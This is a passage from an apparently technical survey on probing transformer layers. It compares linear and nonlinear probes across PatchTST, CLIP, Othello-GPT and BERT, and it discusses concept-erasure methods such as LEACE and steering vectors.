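PatchTST, a forecasting model, shows the predicted pattern better than any of the language models. It is a transformer that predicts future values of a series, such as the temperature of an electrical transformer, and each of its tokens contains 16 consecutive measurements. In *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, Kim and Kim (2026) probed single tokens for three statistics of those measurements: their variance, the average squared difference between consecutive measurements, and how evenly their power is spread over frequencies. The probe predicted which quarter of the range a statistic fell in, so chance was 25%.

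At the embedding, before any attention or MLP, linear probes scored 30% to 42% and MLP probes 91% to 99%. For variance it is possible to prove that a linear probe must struggle. The embedding turns the measurements $x$ into $Wx + b$, so any linear score computed from it has the form

$$s(x) = w^\top x + c, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad s(x) + s(-x) = 2c.$$

A stretch of data $x$ and its mirror image $-x$ have the same variance, so a linear probe for variance faces the same obstacle as one for "$a$ differs from $b$". No threshold on the probe's output can put both members of a high-variance pair above it and both members of a low-variance pair below it. A linear probe can still beat chance if, for example, real data contain one mirror image more often than the other.

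The first transformer layer made the statistics much easier to read linearly in data recorded every 15 minutes. The linear probe's average accuracy rose from 37% to about 77%, while the MLP probe's stayed close to 99%, so the gap shrank from about 62 points to 22. On hourly data from the same kind of source, the linear probe's accuracy rose only from 37% to 41%, and the gap barely changed. The next two layers added little.

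Most of the increase came from the model's own MLP, which can approximately compute squares. When Kim and Kim trained a version without attention, the first layer improved linear accuracy by an average of 28.8 points over eight datasets, compared with 26.7 points in the full model. PatchTST ends in a linear map, as a language model does, which may lead training to favour linear encodings of whatever helps the forecast. Kim and Kim stress that their probes do not show whether the forecast depends on these statistics.

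The wide gap at the embedding is weaker evidence about the network than it seems. As Kim and Kim explain, the embedding keeps all 16 measurements, so an MLP probe can undo it and calculate the variance from the raw data. The statistics are "nonlinearly encoded" at the embedding by the definition used for the probe gap, but only in the same sense that they are in the data file.

### A gap that closes because information fades

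CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, also has a wide gap in its early layers, but the gap closes for a different reason. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, Garg and Shani (2026) studied CLIP's 12-layer text encoder using captions of up to five short sentences, such as "A cup is on a table." They trained probes to predict a spatial relation in a caption from 16 options, then changed only that relation, for instance from "on" to "beneath", and counted how often the probe predicted the new one. They probed the end-of-caption token because CLIP compares that token's vector with the picture.

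| Representation | Linear score | MLP score |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.359 | 0.218 |
| Layer 2 | 0.045 | 0.214 |
| Layer 4 | 0.111 | 0.177 |
| Layer 8 | 0.070 | 0.111 |
| Layer 10 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| Layer 12 | 0.066 | 0.086 |

The scores are accuracy minus chance, so zero means guessing. The MLP was ahead of the linear probe by 17 points at layer 2, and the gap had disappeared by layer 10. It closed because the MLP's score fell, while the linear score was low at layer 2 and only slightly higher at layer 10. The relation had therefore become hard to recover with either probe, although the gap alone would suggest that it went from nonlinear to linear.

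The network still encoded the relation at the last layer, although the end token retained little of it. When Garg and Shani probed the relation's own tokens at that layer, a linear probe scored 0.930, and the highest possible score was 0.938.

In the first row of the table, where the probes used a plain count of the caption's words, the MLP scored about the same as on layer 2, but the linear probe did far better than on any layer. So the relation was linearly accessible in the words, and this model's first layers made it less linear by encoding it in the end token in a form that a linear probe mostly can't detect. The scores come from one split of the data with only 242 test captions, so each is uncertain by several points. The 17-point gap is probably real, but the smaller ones between layers 4 and 8 may not be.

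### Early and late gaps side by side

In this table, positive numbers are the percentage points by which the nonlinear probe outperformed the linear one. For Li and Subramani's models, the late gap is measured three quarters of the way through the layers, because their MLP probe often failed at the last layer.

| Model | Property | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 models, English (median) | Inflection | 0 (start) | 0 |
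| 20 models, English (average) | Word identity | 0 (start) | +6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Russian | Word identity | 0 (start) | −3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Stated spatial relation | 0 (layer 8) | −3 (layer 24) |
| Whisper | Speaking style | −2 (first layer) | −1 (last layer) |
| CLIP text encoder | Spatial relation | +17 (layer 2) | 0 (layer 10) |
| PatchTST, 15-minute data | Three statistics of the token | +62 (embedding) | +22 (after layer 1) |

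Some early layers show a wide gap between the linear and nonlinear probes, but only in PatchTST does the gap shrink because the linear probe catches up. None of the rows for language models shows the predicted pattern, and word identity in English shows the opposite pattern. This is evidence against the claim that early nonlinearity is typical.

This isn't strong evidence, because the properties tested favour linear probes. Inflection and word identity are largely properties of the word itself, and the sentence states the spatial relation explicitly. Theory predicts a wide gap between linear and nonlinear probes for properties that combine several components by a rule, but none of these language-model studies tested such a property. The closest case is Yang and colleagues' experiment on which way a viewer faces. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the MLP's accuracy also rose until layer 20, so the early layers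 did not yet encode the answer in a form that the MLP could fully decode.

### Controls for a probe that does the computing

PatchTST shows that a large enough probe can compute a property that the network itself has not computed. Random labels cannot detect this. Kim and Kim gave each token its own random label, and their linear probes stayed near chance, at no more than 26.4%, but they acknowledge that this check doesn't measure a probe's capacity. Even Hewitt and Liang's control task would not detect the problem, because a probe that calculates a variance has learned a rule that works on new data rather than memorised its training examples.

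A more useful control is to train the same two probes on the input. If the gap is as wide there, it comes from how the property is defined, not from the network's processing. In PatchTST the embedding is a reversible linear map, so the raw measurements would give nearly the same gap as the embedding. In CLIP, the gap was −14 points on word counts and +17 at layer 2, so the change must have happened inside the encoder. The comparison is imperfect because a list of word counts has many more entries than CLIP's vector, and the MLP performed poorly on it.

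Varying the size of the MLP also helps. It needs only two hidden units to compute whether $a$ differs from $b$, but many more to compute the variance of 16 measurements accurately. A property that a tiny MLP can recover is close to linear, and the next layer could extract it with little computation. If accuracy keeps rising as the probe grows, the probe is probably doing a substantial part of the computation.

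Random labels, raw inputs and smaller probes all leave one problem in place, which is that the nonlinear probe may be worse than the linear one for reasons unrelated to the encoding. Adding a direct linear path to the MLP would remove most of it:

$$g(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(Wh + b + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1h)\big).$$

With $W_2 = 0$ the combined probe is an ordinary linear probe, so it can represent everything a linear probe can. If a researcher trains both with the same loss and chooses the penalty separately at each layer, a clearly negative gap can come only from overfitting or failed training. A positive gap then measures what the hidden units add, without the 64-unit bottleneck that may have held back the MLP in GPT-2 Small.

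## Small models trained on games and artificial data

The state of a board game depends on many tokens and follows strict rules, unlike inflection or word identity. A short program can compute the state of the board after every move, so the labels contain no errors. Researchers also know exactly what the training data contains, and the network is small enough that they can examine every attention head or retrain it with one change.

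### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the state of a square may depend on much of the game so far.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer GPT-type transformer on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. Each token names the square of one move. The network, which they call Othello-GPT, learned to predict the next move without being given the rules or the board. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the error was still only 0.02% when they removed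 one of the four possible opening moves, and with it a quarter of the game tree, from the training data.

They then trained linear and nonlinear probes on every layer to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe got wrong.

| Layer | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.9 | 11.3 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 13.0 |
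| 3 | 20.4 | 4.8 | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20.6 | 3.4 | 17.2 |
| 5 | 21.1 | 2.4 | 18.7 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 1.8 | 19.8 |
| 7 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 20.5 |
| 8 | 23.1 | 4.6 | 18.5 |

These figures show the opposite of the usual pattern. The linear probe's error hardly changes and rises slightly after layer 3, while the gap nearly doubles between layers 1 and 7. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board is essentially nonlinear.

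*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the objection that the nonlinear probe, rather than the network, may have computed the board. This is unlikely, because on the layers of an untrained network the nonlinear probe's error was 25.4% to 26.4%, only one to three points below the linear probe's. An MLP of that size evidently can't work out the board from a random mixture of the moves, so the trained layers must have computed most of it.

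### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023) probed the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move. When it is black's turn, black discs are "mine" and white discs are "yours", and one move later the labels swap. With these labels, a linear probe recovered the board almost perfectly. They also probed for whether the latest move had flipped each disc.

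| Layer | Mine, yours or empty (accuracy, %) | Flipped by the latest move (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.9 | 74.8 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 85.8 |
| 3 | 97.2 | 91.6 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 94.8 |
| 5 | 99.0 | 96.4 |
| 6 | 99.4 | 97.1 |
| 7 | 99.6 | 96.8 |
| 8 | 99.5 | 96.3 |

The new labels suit the task because the rule for legal moves is the same for both colours and depends on which discs belong to the player making the move. The network predicts moves for each side in turn, so it can use one rule for both if it encodes discs relative to that player. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to every other move, and so only to one player's moves.

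Their paper also lists accuracy for the colour labels at each layer, but those rows seem to be offset by one layer from the row for relative labels. The colour rows start at 62% and 63%, apparently at the embedding, and the row for the nonlinear probe matches the layer 1 figure of Li and colleagues in its second column rather than its first. The relative row agrees to within 0.1 points with the accuracies that Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, measured after layers 1 to 8 of their own Othello network. Comparing the rows column by column would therefore exaggerate the advantage of the relative labels in the early layers.

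### Why the two sets of labels differ

For an occupied square, let $m$ be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. Let $t$ be +1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The colour $c$, with +1 for black, is then

$$c = t \cdot m.$$

As in the example with $a$ and $b$, a small nonlinear probe can recover the colour from $m$ and $t$, but a linear probe cannot.

The size of the linear probe's error supports this explanation. In Li and colleagues' data, always guessing "empty" is wrong 47% of the time, so 47% of the squares hold a disc. A probe that identified every empty square but guessed each disc's colour at random would be wrong 23.5% of the time. The linear probe's error was between 20.4% and 23.1% at every depth, so it did little more than find the empty squares.

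The formula also explains why the gap between the linear and nonlinear probes for colour widens with depth. Between layers 1 and 7, the linear probe's error on relative labels fell from 9.1% to 0.4%. The nonlinear probe can combine this improving signal with the turn, and its error on colours fell from 11.3% to 1.7%, while the error of the linear colour probe, which cannot combine them, stayed the same. The gap therefore grew because relative labels became more linearly encoded, although a growing gap can look like increasing nonlinearity.

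A wide gap therefore depends on the choice of labels as well as the representation. Before concluding that a network encodes something nonlinearly, a researcher has to check whether the labels combine simpler variables that the network encodes linearly. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravity, with a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear encoding of distance or a linear encoding of squared distance, which is the quantity Newton's law uses.

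Someone who is free to relabel a property may find labels that make it look linear just by trying enough of them. In Othello, one simple rule defines the new labels for all 64 squares, so there is little opportunity for such a search. Nanda and colleagues also used the directions to change the network's predictions. They added the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square to the residual stream at every layer, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the board with that disc flipped. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the change to 0.10 with it. When they used the "empty" direction to erase a disc, it fell from 2.73 to 0.02. Li and colleagues had reached 0.12 for flipped discs with a more complicated method, which adjusted the representation by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output matched the new board.

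Garg trained linear and nonlinear probes for both sets of labels on the same 1,000 games and reported the best layer for each set.

| Labels | Layer | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 5 | 0.745 | 0.892 | 0.80 |
| Mine, yours, empty | 6 | 0.986 | 0.985 | 0.81 |

Changing the labels eliminated the 15-point gap. The linear probe for colour is less accurate than a classifier that is given who placed each disc and when but doesn't compute the flips. When Garg gave a linear probe both these placement facts and the network's representation, the representation added 18 points for relative labels but nothing for colours. The relative code therefore includes the effect of the flips, which is the hard part of the task.

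The rise with depth is larger when measured against this floor. The 90.9% that Nanda and colleagues found after layer 1 is about halfway from the floor to a perfect score, and the 99.6% after layer 7 is about 98% of the way. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different games, but it supports the claim that linear encoding increases with depth for a property that takes real computation.

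The early-nonlinearity claim has less support. The evidence is indirect, but it gives no sign that the first layer encodes the full board nonlinearly and that later layers only make this encoding linear. A proper test would compare linear and nonlinear probes for relative labels at layer 1, and the published comparison covers only layer 6. But colour and relative label determine each other once the turn is known. If layer 1 held much more of the board in nonlinear form, the nonlinear probe for colour should have had an error well below the linear probe's 9.1% on relative labels. Its error was 11.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the nonlinear probe also had to work out the turn and the two groups trained their probes differently.

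Calling the code linear does not describe it completely either. Probing 64 squares for three states produces 192 directions, which could in principle be unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe with one vector $r_s$ for each square, one vector $f_c$ for each state, and a linear map $M$ that turns the representation $h$ into a matrix. Its score for state $c$ on square $s$ is

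$$r_s^\top\, M(h)\, f_c.$$

This probe reached 99% accuracy at layer 7 with 58% as many weights as the separate linear probes. A full-size version almost exactly reproduced the directions those probes found. The score is still a weighted sum of the entries of $h$, because $r_s$ and $f_c$ are fixed after training. The encoding is therefore linear, and its directions share a structure that ordinary linear probes do not show.

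### Where the rise comes from

The simplest property of the board is which squares are empty. A square is empty until its token appears in the list of moves, and it stays filled after that because discs never leave the board. The network therefore only has to gather the tokens played so far, which attention can do. Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe for empty squares was 76.8% accurate before the first attention heads and 98.9% accurate after them, before any MLP. Accuracy rose this much because attention brought information to the probed position, where it had not been encoded before, even nonlinearly.

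Working out who owns each disc takes more layers. A network that replayed the game one move at a time would need about as many layers as there are moves, up to 60. Othello-GPT has only eight, so it must use another method, which Nanda and colleagues only partly identified. The linear encoding of flipped discs is one clue, since the flips are the difference between one board and the next.

Hazineh and colleagues trained networks with between one and eight layers. Even a network with one layer and one attention head chose legal moves about 95% of the time, and a linear probe could read much of the board from it. The probe's accuracy after the first layer was similar in networks with one, four and eight layers. That layer is the last in the smallest network but is followed by seven more in the largest, so accuracy apparently depended on how many layers of computation had already taken place,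 with closeness to the output making little difference. This is consistent with the theorems about the output layer, which require a linear encoding of the choice of move but not of the board.

Hazineh and colleagues also tested at which layers the network uses its representation of the board. Changing the representation at a single middle layer altered the network's predictions. The same change had no effect in the last two layers, where the linear probe was 99.5% accurate, or in the one-layer network. They suggest that the representation is complete by the middle of the network and that later layers use it.

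The board therefore stays linearly decodable for at least two layers after changes to it stop affecting the model's predictions. Othello-GPT may need to overwrite less in its late layers than a language model does, because it has 512 dimensions and only 60 possible moves to predict.

The network does not always depend on the full board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the earlier research as a two-step procedure in which the network updates its board and then uses it to find the legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that from around the middle of the game, the network sometimes got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the board, and that this happened more often as the board filled up. Late in the game a larger share of the empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough.

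Other properties of the game change differently with depth. In *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained their own Othello-GPT and found that linear-probe accuracy for the board increased over the layers. They also used sparse autoencoders, which describe each representation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Features that detected stable discs, which no later move can flip, were most common in layers 2 to 4 and rare elsewhere.

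That result is less certain than the probe accuracies. The features varied with the random seed, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that the features may respond to related facts such as occupied corners and edges. They also tested whether a single feature detects stability, which is a stricter test than whether a weighted sum of features does, so a linear probe might show no decline after layer 4.

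### A truth signal that becomes linear through normalisation

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes a small transformer that converts a nonlinear encoding into a linear one within a single layer. Othello-GPT is not a clear example of such a conversion.

Each training sequence has four tokens, a subject and its attribute followed by another subject and attribute, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability $\rho$ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that detects a false first pair can therefore predict the last token better. With many possible attributes, the average gain is

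$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits per sequence, which is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Real text has a similar pattern. In a collection of news articles, two events from the same article were both marked as certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict.

After training, the attention layer compares the attribute it expects with the one it sees. Let $g(x)$ be the correct attribute of subject $x$, and $g^{-1}(y)$ the subject to which attribute $y$ belongs. Write $e$ for input vectors, $u$ for output vectors and $W$ for the layer's weights. In the simplest case, the layer computes

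$$W(e_x + e_y) = \alpha\,\big(e_{g^{-1}(y)} - e_x\big) + \beta\,\big(u_{g(x)} - u_y\big).$$

Both brackets are zero for a true pair, but for a false pair the four vectors remain, and they point in a different direction for each false pair. The network therefore encodes truth in the length of the resulting vector. The paper proves that no flat boundary separates true from false pairs at this stage.

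The next step, normalisation, divides the whole representation by its length. All sequences share some components, such as the one that marks a token's position. True pairs have shorter vectors before normalisation, so the division leaves these shared components larger for them. The paper proves that a weighted sum can then separate true pairs from false ones. By the strict definition, truth is nonlinearly encoded before normalisation and linearly accessible after it.

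In a version with learned embeddings and attention, linear probes were also at chance before normalisation and succeeded after it. With 512 subjects and 99% true sequences, the network memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches, but the linear truth signal appeared only after about 7,500. Around the same time, the network began to give the correct attribute a lower probability in false sequences. A larger share of true sequences delayed the signal, as expected from the smaller gain, and with only true sequences it never appeared. Transformers with two to nine layers, trained on real facts written in English, also memorised the facts before the signal appeared.

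The result matters for probing larger models because, in most of them, each attention or MLP block reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, while probes often read the stream itself. A linear probe could then miss a property that the next block receives in linear form. The paper presents normalisation as one possible mechanism by which large models encode truth. In Pythia-6.9B, however, the truth signal builds up over many layers, which a single normalisation would not explain.

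### Facts that a probe can read from a name

How the training data presents a fact can also determine whether a linear probe finds it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) generated biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography has six sentences, which give the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained GPT-2-style models on this text from scratch, then trained linear classifiers on the last layer to predict the six facts at several points in each biography. They call these probes nearly linear because they also allowed a small adjustment to the input embeddings.

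When every person had a single biography with the sentences in a fixed order, the model learned to reproduce the text almost perfectly. Yet the probe for the employer was only about 2% accurate until the token just before the employer's name, where it reached 99.5%. Always guessing the most common employer would have been 1.5% accurate. When each person had five biographies with different wording and sentence order, the probe was 99.9% accurate before the text had stated any of the six facts.

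Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to the order of the sentences. In the fixed order, the birth date, city, university and subject always come before the employer, and together they identify the person about as well as the name does, so the model can learn to predict the employer from them. Shuffling the sentences keeps the model from relying on these details, because the employer may come first, when only the name is available.

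The difference affects how well the model can answer questions about people. After training on questions about half of the people, it correctly answered 9.7% of questions about the other half if it had seen a single biography of each person, and 96.6% if it had seen varied ones. Varied text about other people also helped. When the training data combined people who had one biography each with a second group who had varied biographies, accuracy for the first group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own text had not changed.

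The linear probe scores low at the name, seemingly because the representation there lacks the employer, even though the model's weights contain it. Nonlinear encoding could also explain the low score, but when Allen-Zhu and Li made the probe more flexible by also allowing small adjustments to the weights inside the transformer, accuracy did not improve significantly.

The probes covered only the last layer, so the results do not show how linear accessibility changes with depth. But they show that linear accessibility at one layer and position can differ by almost 100 points between two models with the same architecture and the same facts. Studies that average over famous and obscure subjects may therefore mix facts that a model has linked to a subject's name with facts it can produce only in a familiar context.

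### From small models to large ones

The dependence on labels follows from algebra and applies to a network of any size. It could matter for the experiment on which way a viewer faces, where nonlinear probes did better than linear ones in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model may encode the direction relative to a different reference point from the one the researchers chose, and labels based on the model's reference point might narrow the gap between the probes.

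The board representation found in one small network also appears in other language models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. A linear map closely aligned the final-layer representations of different models, so they had learned similar features of the game. These models learned from large numbers of game records, and the study does not show that a model trained on ordinary text would represent what the text describes as completely. It also does not compare layers.

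Othello-GPT's near-perfect representation of the board probably depends on its training data. In a game of random legal moves, every prediction depends on the board, so training constantly rewards tracking all of it. Li and colleagues trained the same architecture on about 140,000 games between human players, and it learned much less. It predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time. The nonlinear probe's error on colours was lowest at layer 4, at 9.4%, and rose to 12.4% by layer 8, whereas the network trained on random games had its lowest error at layer 7. Changing the amount and kind of data was enough to move the best layer from near the end of the network to the middle. Ordinary text resembles the human games more than the random ones, since people write with purposes, which often let a model predict their words without tracking everything they describe.

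Researchers also have no complete list of variables for large models, as they did for Othello. The rules of Othello define the state of every square, which made it easy to try a second set of labels and check it against the board. No program computes the correct sentiment, truth or political perspective of a text, so a researcher who finds a wide gap between linear and nonlinear probes has no comparable way to work out which simpler variables might remove it.

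## Erasing and steering properties at different depths

Belinkov's survey stresses that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the property. Researchers test whether it does by changing the representation as the model runs and measuring the effect on its output. They either erase a property to see what the model can no longer do, or add one to see whether the output changes to match.

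### Erasing one direction after another

The simplest way to erase a property is to take the direction $w$ that a linear probe found, scaled to length one, and remove it from every vector:

$$h' = h - (w^\top h)\,w.$$

After erasure, the original probe fails, but a new one may still recover the property. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a layer stores a label $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$. Erasing the first entry leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe reads the label from the second. In small networks trained on tasks such as counting brackets, a new probe trained after erasure scored within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 cases.

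*Iterative nullspace projection* therefore repeats the step. It trains a linear classifier, removes the directions that classifier uses, and trains another on what is left, until no classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used this method to erase six properties from BERT's last layer, then measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Without erasure, BERT predicted it 94% of the time. As a control, the paper also removed the same number of random directions.

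| Property | Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
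| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find phrase boundaries easily, but erasing them did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure (0.085). The large drops are harder to interpret. Erasing grammatical relations left only 30 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful.

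### Erased properties that come back

Elazar and colleagues also erased the 12 part-of-speech tags from one layer at a time and trained new probes on all the layers after it. Erasing the tags from any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, while erasing them from a layer in the second half of the network lowered it by 17 to 46 points.

After an early erasure, later layers made part of speech linearly accessible again. They must have computed it from information the erasure left behind. For example, a vector may still identify a word as *the*, which determines the word's part of speech even if no weighted sum of the vector's entries gives the tag directly. This is good evidence that a transformer's layers can turn a nonlinear encoding into a linear one. However, it doesn't show that early layers normally encode part of speech nonlinearly, because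 before the erasure, linear probes were more than 80% accurate at every layer.

When BERT had to predict a hidden word, however, later layers recovered little of the erased tag information. After erasure from layer 2, probes on the later layers were only 33% to 42% accurate, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common tag. This may be because the word is hidden, so BERT can't use it to work out the tag again.

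### What LEACE guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated projections with a single step. It rests on a theorem that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. One direction of the proof is short. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, and suppose that $\mathbb{E}[h \mid y] = \mathbb{E}[h]$ for every class $y$. Jensen's inequality then gives

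$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(Wh+b,\,y)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathcal{L}(W\,\mathbb{E}[h\mid y]+b,\;y)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathcal{L}(W\,\mathbb{E}[h]+b,\;y)\big].$$

The right side is the loss of a probe that gives the same answer for every input. The theorem is about loss, not accuracy, so even though the class averages are equal in the exclusive-or example, a hand-picked line can still get three of the four points right.

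LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. For two classes whose averages differ by $\delta$, with overall mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, its formula reduces to

$$h' = h - \frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta.$$

Every vector moves only along the line that joins the two class averages. With 18 classes, LEACE removes 17 dimensions.

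Making the class averages equal does not remove all information about the class. Suppose a representation has two entries, $u$ and $v$. In class A, $v$ is 1 and $u$ is either −1 or 1. In class B, $v$ is −1 and $u$ is either −3 or 3. The class averages are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, so LEACE sets $v$ to zero and leaves $u$ unchanged, and the absolute value of $u$ still identifies the class.

| Class | $u$ after erasure | Average of $u$ | Variance of $u$ | ReLU($u$) + ReLU($-u$) |
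|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 or 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −3 or 3 | 0 | 9 | 3 |

A linear probe trained on $u$ does no better than chance. As in the exclusive-or example, the next MLP could add the last column to the residual stream, and a linear probe would then separate the classes perfectly. Something similar may have happened in BERT when part of speech became decodable again after being erased in early layers.

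### Part of speech under LEACE

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments. For two of the three properties, nullspace projection now hurt word prediction less than removing random directions did, so it gave no evidence that the model uses those two. LEACE hurt word prediction more than its random control for all three. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 86.8% when LEACE removed grammatical relations, to 71.0% when it removed the 45 tags, and to 90.2% when it removed the 12 tags. BERT seems to use all three properties, but most of the original drop for grammatical relations came from nullspace projection itself.

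The LEACE paper also erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time. The effect on word prediction was mild until layer 8 and greatest at layer 11, whereas linear probes for part of speech do best in earlier layers. The recovery that Elazar and colleagues observed suggests that erasing from early layers may have a weak effect because later layers rebuild what was removed. After an edit at layer 11, only one layer remains. Erasing from a single layer therefore measures both how much the model relies on the property there and how well later layers can restore it, so the peak at layer 11 may not mean that BERT uses part of speech mainly in that layer.

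*Concept scrubbing* prevents most of this repair by applying LEACE at the input of every layer. It works forward from the first layer and fits each later eraser to the already edited activations, because each edit changes what the following layers receive. The table shows how well language models then predicted text, in bits per byte (a logarithmic form of perplexity, where lower is better). SAL is an older linear erasure method, and the last column gives the score for predicting from token frequencies alone.

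| Model | No change | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
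| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* concludes that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. The evidence that they rely on it is convincing, since the nonlinear traces that LEACE leaves behind were clearly not enough for the models to work normally. How heavily they rely on it is less certain. Three of the Pythia models did worse than a table of token frequencies, which loss of part of speech alone can't explain. The edits probably also pushed the activations outside the range that later layers were trained on. The random control is weak, because a random direction in a large model usually carries much less variance than one that separates nouns from verbs. Because the experiment edits all layers at once, it cannot show which of them use the property.

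*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) argues from a similar experiment that nonlinearly encoded syntax has a negligible effect in translation and semantic parsing. Part of its evidence is that linear probes failed after erasure with LEACE, but LEACE guarantees this failure whether or not nonlinear information remains.

### Erasing nonlinear information

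To stop a nonlinear probe, an eraser has to make the classes alike in more than their averages. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to match the whole distribution of each class. They search for a projection that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z,z') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,z),$$

where $x, x'$ are projected vectors from one class, $z, z'$ are from the other, and $k$ is a Gaussian similarity that is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The expression is zero only when the two distributions are the same. In the table above it would stay positive, because the values of $u$ differ between the classes.

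They tested the method on BERT vectors of short biographies. Before erasure, an MLP identified the person's gender with 99.4% accuracy. After LEACE and a projection down to 150 dimensions, its accuracy was 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected from guessing. But accuracy at predicting occupation also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%. In a separate test on a version of the same biographies, LEACE alone lowered a linear classifier's occupation accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

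Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, equalise the class averages with LEACE, remove the largest differences in covariance, and then repeatedly train an MLP probe and move the vectors so that it predicts the property less well. Methods like this have weaker guarantees than LEACE. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove a formal guarantee for their own method under stated assumptions, and note that earlier nonlinear methods had none.

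Nonlinear erasure could test the early-nonlinearity claim more directly than a probe can. If early layers hold a property nonlinearly and the model depends on it, nonlinear erasure there should do much more damage than linear erasure, and the difference should shrink with depth. Saillenfest and Lemberger could not test this because they edited finished embeddings rather than the layers of a running model. Such a test would also be hard to interpret, since the extra damage might come from other properties that the eraser removed by accident, as the loss of occupation information shows.

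### Steering and the model's own readout

Steering adds a direction to the residual stream instead of removing one. The usual direction is the difference between the average vectors of two groups of prompts, $d = \bar h_{\text{target}} - \bar h_{\text{other}}$, and the edited vector is $h + \alpha d$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers have used steering to change the moves that Othello-GPT predicts.

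Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, looked for a measurement that predicts which layers will respond to steering. Billa applied the model's own unembedding to each intermediate layer, a technique called the *logit lens*, instead of training a linear probe, and counted how often the correct next token ranked first. For comparison, Billa repeated the count with an MLP that adjusted each layer's vector before the unembedding was applied. Billa calls the difference between the two scores the probe gap.

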